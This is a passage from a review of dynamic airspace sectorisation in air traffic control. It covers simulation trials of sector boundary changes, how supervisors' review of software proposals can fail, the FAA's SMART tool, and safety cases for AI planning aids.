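| Acceptability, from 1 to 7 | – | 6.66 | 6.04 | 4.46 |

The large changes did the most to keep sectors within the limit, but they also caused the most work and got the lowest acceptability ratings. The differences between large changes and fixed sectors were statistically significant for time above the limit, workload and late handovers. Most of the smaller differences were not significant, which is unsurprising with four participants.

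The workload ratings also became more even, but apparently because the less busy controllers got busier. A rating one standard deviation above the average was about 5.5 with fixed sectors and about 5.9 with large changes, so the busiest controllers do not seem to have had any relief. This would look like a success if only the balance between sectors were measured.

A handover was late if an aircraft entered a sector before that sector's controller had accepted it. With large changes, this happened almost four times a minute. The simulation did not enforce the usual rule that a controller turns an aircraft away if the next sector has not accepted it. In a real control room, controllers would have had to give some of these aircraft extra instructions, adding to their workload.

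The more serious errors showed no such pattern. Controllers let aircraft get well inside the minimum separation once with fixed sectors, twice with small changes, five times with medium changes and never with large ones. Homola and colleagues examined each case and blamed none on the boundary changes. But each condition had only four hours of traffic, far too little to show that changing sectors is safe.

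The designs also differed in how much they were revised before the trial. The researchers revised the small-change designs after asking experienced controllers to comment on them, but left the others almost untouched to test their limits. These revisions may explain part of the high acceptability of the small changes.

#### Work during and after a change

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Dynamic Sector Boundary Changes on Air Traffic Controllers*, used data from the same simulation to separate the work of the transition from the work of the new sectors. In the few minutes around a change, the average workload rating was 5.12 on a seven-point scale, 16.9% higher than the 4.38 recorded at the same times with fixed sectors. Between changes, it was 5.16, 12.7% higher than the 4.58 with fixed sectors. These percentages compare ratings, so they do not show how much more work controllers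 had.

The increase during a change depended partly on how much airspace moved. Jung and colleagues fitted this line to the 36 boundary changes:

M = 0.97 + 0.0054V

V is the average percentage change in sector volume. M is the workload rating during the change divided by the rating at the same time with fixed sectors. A 20% change in volume gives an M of 1.08, or 8% more workload, and a 50% change gives 24% more. The line explains only 41% of the variation in M. Larger volume changes also meant more handovers, so the trial could not show which of the two made the work harder.

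The extra workload between changes is more worrying for sector design, because it would last as long as the new sectors stayed open. It was higher when crossing points moved closer to a boundary and when more flights spent less than a minute in a sector. Each factor explained roughly 30% of the variation. These results support two of the geometric rules that sector-drawing programs use, though confirming the cause would require a trial that varied each factor separately.

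### How often to change, and how much notice to give

NASA's evidence on the frequency and notice of changes is weaker than its evidence on their size. In the 2009 study, researchers chose three minutes' notice after practice runs and used it throughout. They varied the time between changes, but also changed the traffic and the timing of its peaks, so the effect of frequency cannot be isolated.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the 2009 simulation that three minutes was sometimes too short and about five would be better. Frequent changes were usually workable, but coordinating them took so much effort that the team advised making changes involving several sectors normally no more than once an hour. They also recommended making each change early enough to prepare for the traffic peak, but not so early that the forecast is unreliable, and preferably when traffic is light.

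A rough calculation supports the advice on notice. If traffic is evenly spread, a sector with 20 aircraft that gains 24% more airspace takes in about five aircraft. DLR uses a figure of 28 seconds for each handover within a centre, so five handovers would take two minutes and 20 seconds of the three-minute period. The controller also has to hand over aircraft from the airspace the sector is losing and keep the rest apart. NASA's automatic radio transfers would have saved some of that time.

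Controllers' familiarity with a new sector layout may matter as much as how much notice they get of the change. Lee and colleagues report that an earlier FAA simulation using pre-defined airspace pointed to less coordination and better balanced workload. Jung and colleagues note that controllers in the earlier studies had trained on the configurations, which changed at set times. In the 2009 study, participants first saw each new boundary three minutes before they had to work with it. This difference supports approving sector shapes in advance, although the studies also differed in other ways.

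### Changing sectors instead of rerouting flights

NASA's August 2010 simulation gives the best evidence that changing sectors can help traffic. Storms pushed flights into busy Kansas City sectors above 34,000 feet. Four planners, acting as supervisors and flow managers, tried to keep each sector to 22 aircraft, while eight retired controllers worked the traffic. In six of the 12 runs, the planners could only reroute flights. In the other six, they first chose one of eight prepared sector configurations, then rerouted flights if a sector was still overloaded. The forecasting and rerouting tools were the same in all 12 runs, so better tools cannot explain the difference in results.

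With sector changes, the planners rerouted an average of 65 aircraft per run, compared with 93 without the changes. Avoiding the overload added an average of 0.26 nautical miles to each flight instead of 2.05, saving about 1,000 nautical miles per run across some 575 aircraft. The test airspace held 8% more aircraft on average. Controllers gave positive ratings to both the sector designs and the procedure for changing them.

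Aircraft came slightly too close together twice in the runs with sector changes and four times in the other runs, which also had a more serious loss of separation. As in 2009, these numbers are too small to show that one method is safer.

The conditions were favourable, as about 90% of the flights were in level cruise, all had digital links to controllers, and the software detected conflicts and suggested solutions. Lee and colleagues say that the concept needs further tests with more complex traffic and a mix of equipment. A European centre with many climbing and descending flights may therefore not see the same reduction in reroutes as was found over Kansas City.

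The planners wanted more than 30 minutes to choose and carry out a change. They said eight configurations were too many and three would have been ideal. One supervisor worried about changes that crossed between two areas of the centre, because controllers would not know their new neighbours' sectors well.

### Milan controllers and a longer warning

*Supporting Air Traffic Controllers During Sector Configuration Changes in Dynamic Airspace Configuration* (Karahasanovic, Nilsson and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that gave controllers much longer warning of sector changes. The paper describes it as the first of its kind, although NASA's trial came a decade earlier. Five controllers from Italy's Milan centre took part in eight sessions, each with an hour of simulated traffic. EUROCONTROL software had computed the sectors for a busy spring day, and the Italian provider ENAV had checked them.

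In the sessions with changing sectors, the boundaries moved after 20 and 50 minutes. Controllers received a notice 15 minutes before each change and reminders at 10, 5 and 2 minutes. Colours distinguished the old sectors from the new ones, and a second screen showed a side view of how the floor and ceiling would change. In some sessions, a three-dimensional map replaced the side view, but controllers used the map only occasionally, mostly when they were not busy.

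Median workload ratings were the same with fixed and changing sectors, whereas workload had risen in NASA's 2009 trial. On a scale of 1 to 10, the medians were 5 for average workload and 7 for peak workload. Controllers made 9% fewer mouse clicks when the sectors changed, and they rated their understanding of the traffic similarly in both cases.

The longer notice and ENAV's checks may have helped. But the controllers seem to have worked the fixed sectors first, so they could have been more used to the simulator by the time they worked the dynamic ones. One participant said he was unsure whether the dynamic sectors or his own growing confidence had made the workload feel more balanced. Five people are also too few to rule out a modest increase in workload.

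The controllers' comments are more revealing than the averages:

- They sometimes postponed handovers when they were busy just before a change. They wanted changes to happen during quiet periods.
- The reminders were useful but could be distracting. Fifteen minutes' notice suited planners and supervisors, but some thought it was too long for the controllers talking to aircraft.
- They had trouble seeing the vertical limits of neighbouring sectors, so they looked at one another's screens.
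- One controller sent a flight to the wrong colleague because the display was zoomed in and part of the new sector was out of view.
- Some aircraft crossed a corner of a sector so briefly that the handover was wasted work.

Sector changes every 30 minutes worked well enough in Milan, while NASA's researchers had recommended about one an hour. Karahasanovic and colleagues concluded that avoiding changes while any of the controllers was busy mattered more than the interval between them. This is difficult, since a supervisor usually changes sectors because at least one controller is getting too busy.

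### Larger European validations

SESAR's published results cover more centres than the NASA and Milan trials but give less detail. SESAR JU reports 10% more capacity at peak times and 5% fewer delayed flights with the tool that helps supervisors merge and split approved sectors. Supervisors and flow managers used the tool in the validation, but the published summary does not give the number of participants, the airspace or the baseline for the percentages, so it is hard to tell how far the results would apply elsewhere. The tool also gave earlier warning of overloads, which could have helped even when the configuration stayed the same.

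The later project on more flexible sectors, PJ.09-W2-44, used computer-only simulations, simulations with controllers, and trials in which the software ran alongside live operations without affecting them. SESAR JU reports less delay, fewer traffic restrictions and acceptable workload for controllers. Workload was better balanced when planners chose the configuration carefully. The number of minor losses of separation was similar with and without the new method. These are summary findings without figures, and they cover changes to flights as well as to sectors, so it is unclear how much the computed sectors contributed.

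The project warns against sector shapes that differ radically from existing ones, because controllers have no experience of them and may lose track of the traffic. Smaller, more frequent changes sometimes work better. The smaller size fits NASA's finding, but the greater frequency doesn't fit its advice to change sectors about once an hour.

According to the recommendations, the best time to design the changes with current tools is the day before, well ahead of the six-hour window that the project emphasised. SESAR JU considered the concept ready for industrial development but called for a full safety assessment and work on training and licences.

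ENAV planned a follow-up simulation in Milan for May 2025 under a project called HARMONIC. The new software would take account of storms and military areas as well as traffic, and use a neural network to estimate workload. Its design reflects some of the earlier lessons. It builds sectors from parts of existing ones, uses only combinations that operational staff have approved, and keeps each configuration open for at least an hour. The published plan, which contains no results, was to test the software with traffic from a busy day in August 2023 and again with 20–25% more flights.

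#### The Madrid simulation

According to CORDIS, SMARTS also planned a trial with people, a real-time simulation of sector design and configuration in the Madrid centre's airspace. It is unclear whether the trial took place or, if it did, what controllers thought of the sectors.

SMARTS later described two exercises that would contribute to a validation report due by November 2025. One used fast-time simulation, in which a computer runs the traffic without controllers. *Registration Open*, an invitation to SMARTS's final workshop in Madrid, announces that the project had reached technology readiness level 2, an early stage that a project can reach without showing that controllers can work its sectors. The Madrid results from Lema-Esposto and colleagues came from recorded traffic, so they are evidence only about the computed configurations.

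#### AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol

AI4REALNET has published a broader plan for testing AI in control rooms. According to CORDIS, the protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, shared between power grids, railways and air traffic. Some indicators measure the software's reliability, efficiency and ability to adapt. Other programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to measure how well the system recovers. The protocol also covers users' workload, trust in the software and ease of use.

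By September 2025, the project had upgraded the BlueSky air traffic simulator and demonstrated its framework on air traffic, but CORDIS reports no results from controllers. A useful trial for sector design would apply these measures to both the supervisors who accept a proposal and the controllers who have to work the new sectors.

### Whether people improved the software's plans

In January 2013, NASA tested a tablet tool that planned how to merge and split sectors over two hours, including when to add a second controller to a sector. Lee, Mogford and colleagues recruited eight retired staff from the Cleveland centre for the test, which they describe in *An Evaluation of Operational Airspace Sectorization Integrated System (OASIS) Advisory Tool*. It covered five sectors stacked in layers and four situations: a morning rise in traffic, an evening fall, an equipment failure and a storm.

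The participants first made their own plans without the tool. They then rated up to three plans from the software and picked the best. Finally, they chose one of the software's plans and edited it. They rated the acceptability of each plan from 1 to 5.

| Plan | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Participant's own plan | 4.1 |
| Best of the software's plans | 4.4 |
| Software's plan after editing | 4.3 |

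Edited plans were rated slightly lower than the originals, but the difference was not statistically significant. The edited plans used the same sectors as the originals about 80–90% of the time, so most of the edits were minor. When participants chose from a list of plans, they often preferred the second or third, but their favourites did not score significantly higher than the plan the software had ranked first.

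The software appears to have helped the planners more than they helped it. Seven of the eight participants said it had suggested useful configurations they had not considered. In three of the four situations, the software's plans matched the participants' own sectors only about half the time, and its plans changed configuration less often.

Human review may still be useful despite these results. A plan already rated 4.4 out of 5 leaves little room for improvement, and a trial with eight people could easily miss a small benefit. The participants listed important things the software ignored, including controllers' qualifications, staff on breaks and turbulence. They had staff schedules and weather information for the test, but not the knowledge of individual colleagues that a supervisor would have on a real shift. They also worked through the same four situations in the same order each time,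 so practice could have affected the ratings.

The main limitation is that the planners judged the plans themselves and no controllers worked the sectors. An edit could therefore have prevented or caused an overload without affecting the rating. Participants in NASA's 2010 simulation edited some of the computed designs beforehand, and ENAV checked the Milan sectors, but neither trial compared the reviewed sectors with unreviewed versions. A direct test would have controllers work the original and edited sectors with the same traffic, without being told which was which.

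## How human review can fail

A supervisor who can reject a proposal protects traffic only if they recognise a bad one and can still do something about it. In NASA's 2013 trial, experienced staff who edited the software's plans did not clearly improve them, which gives little reason to assume that supervisors will manage this. A supervisor can also do harm by rejecting a good plan, and this mistake is easy to miss because the existing sectors stay in use.

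### What an effective overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a signature on every proposal has no value unless it makes some harm less likely or less severe. The paper's framework gives three conditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening, which the table applies to a supervisor reviewing a sector split.

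| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Forecast, staffing and workload limits before the deadline | The storm forecast is an hour old |
| The person notices it | A display on which an overload stands out | An hourly average hides a ten-minute peak |
| The person interprets it correctly | Knowledge of what the figures mean and how often they are wrong | The supervisor takes a ranking score for a chance of success |
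| The person is able to act | Authority, skill and willingness to refuse | A flow manager can object but not reject |
| The action is feasible | Enough time, and a team for the alternative | The second team has gone home |

The framework also separates people who check single outputs from those who look for patterns and those who enforce the rules. A supervisor may notice one bad split, but it probably takes an engineer with months of records to notice that the software underestimates the same sector every Friday.

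In an appendix on air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues assign the live checks to controllers and supervisors, who can override the software or disable it if it malfunctions. They warn that these checks may fail if controllers are too busy or if nobody is sure whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. Unclear responsibility is a particular risk in sector changes, because the supervisor approves the new boundary but the controllers find out whether it works.

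The framework came out of a research seminar, and its designers tried it by filling in templates for four fields. It is a good checklist, but they did not test whether control centres that follow it have fewer overloads. The appendix describes infeasible oversight as almost unheard of in air traffic control, which seems too optimistic for sector proposals. Its example is a complete equipment failure, but review is also impossible when a proposal arrives two minutes before the deadline, which is much more common.

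### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, can lead a supervisor to approve a split that overloads a team. It can also lead them to overlook a sector that needs splitting when the software does not propose a split. The second error is harder to catch because there is no proposal on the screen to question.

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman found that a reliable conflict-detection aid helped controllers, but when the aid was imperfect, controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. The controllers were looking for conflicts between aircraft rather than approving sector designs, so the size of the effect may differ in sector design.

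One countermeasure is to have supervisors sketch their own plan before they see the software's. Participants in NASA's 2013 trial did this, which gave them a real alternative to compare, but the trial did not test whether it helped them find errors. Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment gives some indirect support, because seeing a recommendation made people more willing to say yes. Sketching a plan first takes time, so it suits decisions made hours ahead better than a sector split due in ten minutes.

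### Too little time

A supervisor under time pressure tends to check whatever is quickest to read. Suppose the display gives the six kinds of information described earlier for each of three options. At 30 seconds per item, reading everything takes nine minutes, not counting phone calls. With five minutes left, the supervisor will probably look at the peak workload, see that it is under the limit, and accept the option.

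Air traffic trials suggest that designers underestimate the time people need. NASA's 2010 planners and CODA's controllers both asked for more time, though we can't tell from their opinions how many errors the shorter times caused.

Safe defaults and earlier deadlines help, and so does reducing what has to be reviewed. With a fixed shortlist like the one TenneT's grid operators use, a supervisor already knows the sector shapes and can use the available minutes to review what is different today, such as the weather and the staff. However, the best configuration for an unusual storm may not be on the shortlist.

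### Checking a forecast against itself

A reviewer with plenty of time may still have no independent information to check the proposal against. If the traffic forecast omits 12 aircraft, the workload in the proposed sectors will look manageable. The reviewer cannot find the missing flights by rechecking the workload chart, because the software used the same forecast to produce both the sectors and the chart.

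In December 2026, Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress an example of a shared error. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, a storm moved faster than the agency's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. Bedford was arguing for better prediction, and he may well be right. But even a better forecast will sometimes be wrong, and everyone who plans from it will then make the same error.

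The remedy is information that does not pass through the software's model, such as a call to the neighbouring centre, pilots' reports or the traffic itself. The traffic animation probably gave such information to ENAV's reviewers, who spotted borders too close to busy traffic, but three people in one study are weak evidence.

### Loss of skill

Supervisors learn to plan sectors by planning them and seeing what happens. If software does most of the planning, they get less practice and less feedback on their own judgement. Gaube and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma, in which using AI may weaken the expertise people need to oversee it.

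There is little direct evidence on whether using AI weakens the skills of supervisors who plan sectors, so the best figures come from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop. Detecting a growth is also a faster and more visual skill than planning a shift, so the result may not apply to supervisors.

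Control centres need staff who can work without the software because equipment fails. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that the FAA stopped flights across the United States on 13 November 2026 after a contractor's work on a network router went wrong. A centre that loses its sector-planning software may have to plan that evening's sectors by hand, with staff who last did so months ago.

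Supervisors could maintain their manual planning skills by practising regularly without the tool, either in a simulator or on quiet shifts. Controllers already have to stay current on the sectors they work, and a centre could set a similar requirement for manual planning. It is not known whether monthly sessions would be enough. A centre could find out by giving supervisors comparable manual planning exercises before it introduces the software and every six months afterwards.

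### Rejecting good proposals

People can also reject advice they should take, which is the opposite of automation bias. This probably happened in the experiment by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, where some controllers turned down disguised replays of their own solutions. They had chosen those solutions themselves, so most of the rejections probably did not correct a dangerous mistake.

A supervisor who refuses every sector change, including good ones, gives up the reduction in reroutes that NASA found in 2010 and may leave a busy team without relief.

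The share of proposals that supervisors accept can't distinguish good judgement from either kind of error. In this invented example, two supervisors each review 100 proposals, of which 80 are correct and 20 are incorrect:

| | Supervisor A accepts | Supervisor A rejects | Supervisor B accepts | Supervisor B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 correct proposals | 76 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 20 incorrect proposals | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
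| Total | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each assess 100 AI proposals for sector design, 20 of which are incorrect. Both accept 80% of the proposals. A rejects 16 of the incorrect ones and only four of the correct ones. B rejects one in five whether the proposal is correct or not, which is no better than choosing at random. A manager who saw only the totals might think they were equally good reviewers.

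A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. If the software improves so that 95 of 100 proposals are correct, and A's judgement stays the same, A will accept about 91. The rate could also rise to 91% because A has stopped reading the proposals.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to know which proposals were incorrect, and this takes a long time to learn from ordinary work when the software is rarely wrong. If 2% of proposals are incorrect and a supervisor reviews 20 a week, it will take about 50 weeks to see 20 incorrect ones. A simulator can present the same number in a day or two, mixed with sound proposals. Experienced controllers would have to agree beforehand on which are which, and leave out cases where they cannot. The results should include both how often supervisors accept incorrect proposals and how often they reject sound ones, because if only missed errors count, a supervisor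 could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Supervisors will also be more alert in a test than at the end of a night shift, so their error rates at work are probably higher than in the test.

### The FAA's SMART tool

The largest current example of this kind of review involves SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), an AI tool that recommends changes to flight routes and schedules. Like a sector planner, it forecasts congestion and offers a proposal to people who manage traffic, but it does not draw or merge sectors. The supplier, Air Space Intelligence, has a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

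The FAA launched SMART around Washington's three main airports on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en route centres on 10 November. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the national command centre, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers decide whether to use them, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

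Officials and the supplier, Air Space Intelligence, both stress that a human makes the decisions. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, calls the human operator "the decider" and "the judge". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI".

Three groups of people therefore see a recommendation before it takes effect, but they may all miss the same errors. If each group caught 80% of bad recommendations and their mistakes were unrelated, fewer than one bad recommendation in 100 would get past all three. But if half of the bad recommendations came from an error in the shared data that none of the groups could see, all of those would get through, so just over half of the bad recommendations would take effect. The real proportions are unknown. The amount of protection depends on whether the local managers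 have information that the specialists in Washington lack, as they may on staffing and local weather.

The FAA says that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights in its first 50 days, or fewer than four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) reports a criticism from the magazine *Airways* that the announcement gave neither a baseline for the savings nor the rate at which facilities accepted the advice. The 180 reroutes could represent nine in ten of 200 recommendations or fewer than one in ten of 2,000. The acceptance rate alone would not show whether facilities rejected the right recommendations.

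In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress cited automation bias and asked how much weight staff must give to the AI's recommendations and whether the FAA logs when staff accept or override them (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They also called for a pause. Democrats on the House transportation committee then requested an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

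The FAA expanded the SMART trial nationally 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. At a hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the agency was still validating the tool with airlines and had expanded the trial because aviation companies and others wanted to test routes outside Washington. He did not name any benchmarks when asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand.

The dispute has sometimes gone beyond the evidence. The ground stop came three days after the expansion, and a later letter from lawmakers mentioned both. But AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor to the ground stop because the tool does not feed information directly into the control system.

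### Pressure to reduce delay

Ranking supervisors by delay gives them a reason to accept proposals, and managers who use SMART could face the same pressure. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* points out that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. The FAA announced its early results in minutes and in gallons of fuel. A local manager who declines a reroute because the receiving sector is short of staff would do worse on those measures.

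There is no good measurement of how often this changes a supervisor's decision. Gaube and colleagues, citing research on other kinds of automation, warn that productivity targets can reward rapid acceptance. More worryingly, CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* (2026) says the lawmakers cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns about the speed of SMART's deployment. The FAA declined to comment and the reports remain unproven, but staff who believe them still have a reason to keep quiet.

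Managers can reduce the pressure by reporting workload and late handovers as well as delay. NASA's 2009 trial supports this, because its large boundary changes would have looked successful to anyone who measured only the time above the aircraft limit.

It also helps if someone outside daily operations can stop the tool. Gaube and colleagues give this power to compliance staff, whose role they clearly separate from operational ones. The FAA says it has embedded a safety officer in the SMART project. The protection this gives depends on whether the officer can halt an expansion. A halt would be easier to justify if the agency had published benchmarks.

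### Responsibility without influence

An organisation can make someone responsible for catching errors without giving them the means to do it. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the nearest person instead of those who chose, designed or configured the system. The researcher M. C. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

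Controllers working with SMART have reason to worry about this. Their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, stated that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART", in WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). It therefore declined to judge the tool's effect on the workforce. The October letter says that some frontline staff had only a few days' notice of the launch and others had none. According to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, however, officials say that testing and employee training came before the national expansion, and that facilities can reject any suggestion.

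Both accounts could be true, because a facility's managers hold its right to refuse. The lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic management specialists can still override a recommendation after local leaders have accepted it. If they can't, it is accurate to say that humans decide, but the controller who receives the extra aircraft can't refuse them. Sector plans raise the same problem, because a supervisor can accept a boundary that several other people have to work with.

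Consulting controllers before a system is finished gives them some real influence, as when CODA asked them about its veto period. In NASA's 2009 trial, controllers preferred the boundary changes that experienced colleagues had reviewed, but those were also the smallest, so the trial is weak evidence for the value of consultation alone.

### What controllers' bodies and providers want

Controllers' organisations generally do not oppose planning software. In *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*, Nick Daniels, president of the American controllers' union, says that "humans will separate airplanes", but also that controllers have lacked a system for managing the national airspace before the day begins. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, has long held that automation should support controllers, who must remain the key element of the system. It also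 holds that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check. This rule is sensible for sector proposals too, and it gives providers a reason to supply the independent information that reviewers need.

Providers put more weight on the weaknesses of the present system. The FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control, and its case for SMART rests largely on problems with human planning. Bedford calls the system "woefully unorganized" in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), because no facility can see the whole national picture. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* adds that airlines and the agency plan from different data on different timelines, so they may discover a conflict only when a flight is at the gate or already in the air. A reviewer who approves changes one facility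 at a time cannot easily fix these problems.

Some approvals may also be worth removing altogether. Suppose 2 of 100 sector proposals are bad, and a supervisor catches one of them but wrongly rejects 5 of the 98 good ones. Review has then prevented one bad change, blocked five useful ones, and delayed the rest while the supervisor read them. This is worthwhile if a bad change can put aircraft at risk and losing a good one only adds a few minutes' delay, but not if both only affect delay.

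*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments from other fields and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

Software can compare hundreds of sector configurations and apply the same limits at any hour, while supervisors differ in how they group the same sectors. But it cannot take into account that the only spare controller has just finished a difficult hour unless somebody enters that information. A provider could reasonably automate the comparison and routine recalculation, and keep human approval for changes that put a team in charge of different airspace.

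## Safety assurance and regulation

Before a provider lets software propose sectors, it has to show that the result will be safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or change is acceptably safe in a stated use. Sector planning needs one argument about each configuration that controllers will work and another about the tool, because even a good configuration can do harm if the tool proposes it at the wrong time or for traffic that never arrives.

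### Approving configurations and approving the tool

If the tool can only choose among configurations that designers have simulated and controllers have trained on, it can still choose a poor one, but it cannot create a sector with a crossing point on its border. The approval of each configuration then provides much of the safety argument, and the tool's safety case can focus on load and timing.

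Approving the configurations does not approve every change between them. In the Madrid scheduling test, the software had 285 configurations available at each five-minute step, which gives 81,225 pairs of before and after configurations. The SMARTS rules on how much may change at once removed 94% of these, leaving about 4,900. Simulating each one would be impractical. A provider could instead approve changes by class, such as all changes that move fewer than five aircraft between teams, and test the hardest cases in each class.

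Shareable blocks make the assurance problem larger but still manageable. Ten blocks that can each join one of two neighbouring sectors give 1,024 layouts. Designers can examine each block in both sectors, but they also need to test awkward combinations, such as a sector that receives all the blocks around it.

Drawing new sectors on the day removes most of this support. The provider would have to approve the rules for drawing sectors and then show that any layout that follows them is workable, including layouts nobody has seen. Current evidence is far from sufficient to support that claim. ENAV's reviewers noticed that a rule about traffic near borders was missing as soon as they looked at computed sectors.

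### From hazards to evidence

A safety case starts with what could go wrong. The table sketches three hazards for a tool that proposes approved configurations.

| Hazard | How it could arise | Safeguards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden overload | The workload estimate misses pilots' calls in bad weather | Spare capacity, a live occupancy alarm, a standby team | Estimates compared with controllers' ratings, sector by sector |
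| Badly timed change | The peak comes early and both teams are busy during the handovers | Minimum notice, and a right to cancel before the first handover | Simulations of the hardest changes, with late handovers counted |
| Corrupted input | Flight plans are missing, or the sector map is out of date | Checks on the age and completeness of data, a second traffic count | Tests with deliberate faults, including plausible ones |

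For sectors drawn on the day, the same table would need more rows, because the shape of the sector becomes a hazard too.

The argument about hidden overload shows how quickly safety margins reduce capacity. In the six-block example, the limit was 40 minutes of work an hour. Suppose the workload estimate can be 10% too low and traffic can exceed the forecast by 20%. A sector's estimated workload can then be no more than 40 ÷ (1.1 × 1.2), or about 30 minutes, if it is to stay within the limit when both happen. The busiest sector in the better two-sector design has an estimated workload of 37 minutes, so the design fails and the supervisor needs a third team or fewer flights. The provider could argue that the 20 minutes left free in every hour already cover some of these errors, but controllers also need that time to think and handle surprises, so the safety case must not count the same minutes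 for both purposes.

Standard safety analysis methods were designed for components that fail. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) notes that fault trees and similar techniques have known limits for software and human factors, and that safety isn't a property of an AI component alone. For example, a tired team can face a hidden overload even when the forecast is within its normal error and the optimiser works as designed.

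Stroeve and colleagues propose a seven-step cycle that assesses each critical scenario in ten areas, such as safety, security and liability, and feeds the results back into the design. They illustrate it with a tool that helps controllers sequence aircraft. The approach is sensible, but little operating experience supports it. Stroeve and colleagues found no AI system with even a medium level of automation in active aviation use, so their lessons are necessarily qualitative.

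### How much credit human review can earn

EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, argues that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Listing "the supervisor will reject unsafe proposals" as a safeguard is therefore insufficient on its own. The agency wants the human to have a workable role, with training, alerts, a means of override and a way to recover, and it tells authorities to ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal operations.

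Human review should count as a safeguard only against a named hazard, and only after the provider has shown that the reviewer has independent information about that hazard, enough time, and a feasible alternative. It should not count as a safeguard against errors that appear in both the software's forecast and the reviewer's display. For errors the reviewer can see, the provider needs to measure the detection rate in a simulator.

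Small tests support only modest claims about how reliably supervisors catch bad proposals. If supervisors catch 18 of 20, the observed rate is 90%, but the provider can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 72%. To claim a rate above 90%, the provider would need a test of at least 29 bad proposals with none missed, and to claim 99% it would need at least 299 with none missed. These figures assume that the test cases resemble the bad proposals that will occur in service, which is hard to establish.

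Suppose one accepted proposal in 200 would be bad without review, and the centre makes 24 changes a day. If reviewers have been shown to catch 72% of bad changes, about one in every 714 changes will be a bad one that they miss, or about one a month. That may be tolerable if the result is a few minutes' delay, but review cannot be the main safeguard if a bad change could overload a team.

### Checking the proposal instead of the proposer

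A good sector plan is hard to find but often easy to check. The optimiser may face trillions of possible groupings, but a checking program only has to examine the one in front of it. On a flat map, 50 blocks share at most 144 borders, so the program can visit every block and border in a fraction of a second. It can confirm that:

- every block belongs to exactly one open sector;
- each sector is connected, or matches an entry in the approved catalogue;
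- the roster has a qualified team for each sector;
- forecast entries and occupancy stay within the limits;
- the change allows the minimum notice, and does not come too soon after the last one.

A program that checks whether each proposed sector is in one piece can be short enough for engineers to test exhaustively on small maps, or even to prove correct. The same check applies whether the proposal came from an integer program, a deep Q-network or a human supervisor, so engineers can show that a sector is in one piece without explaining how a neural network works.

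EASA says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without such verification, the tool needs a level of qualification that matches the risk.

A checker cannot fully verify a sector plan. It can prove that a sector's estimated work adds up to 37 minutes, but not that the controllers will have 37 minutes of work. If it uses the same forecast as the tool that proposed the plan, it will repeat any error in it. Taking the traffic count from a separate source and applying a cruder, more cautious limit can reduce this problem. With a checker, the safety argument for the tool can therefore leave out almost everything about connectivity, staffing and notice, but it must still address workload.

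When the checker rejects a proposed design, the current sectors stay in use, so the checker must test those against the same limits. It also needs its own protected copy of the sector map. If the checker and the design program both read the same outdated file, the checker will not detect the error.

### Learning assurance

The argument also covers the parts of the tool that learn from data. EASA calls the work on these parts learning assurance. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe it as planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model also has to meet its requirements, cope with new data and withstand small disturbances.

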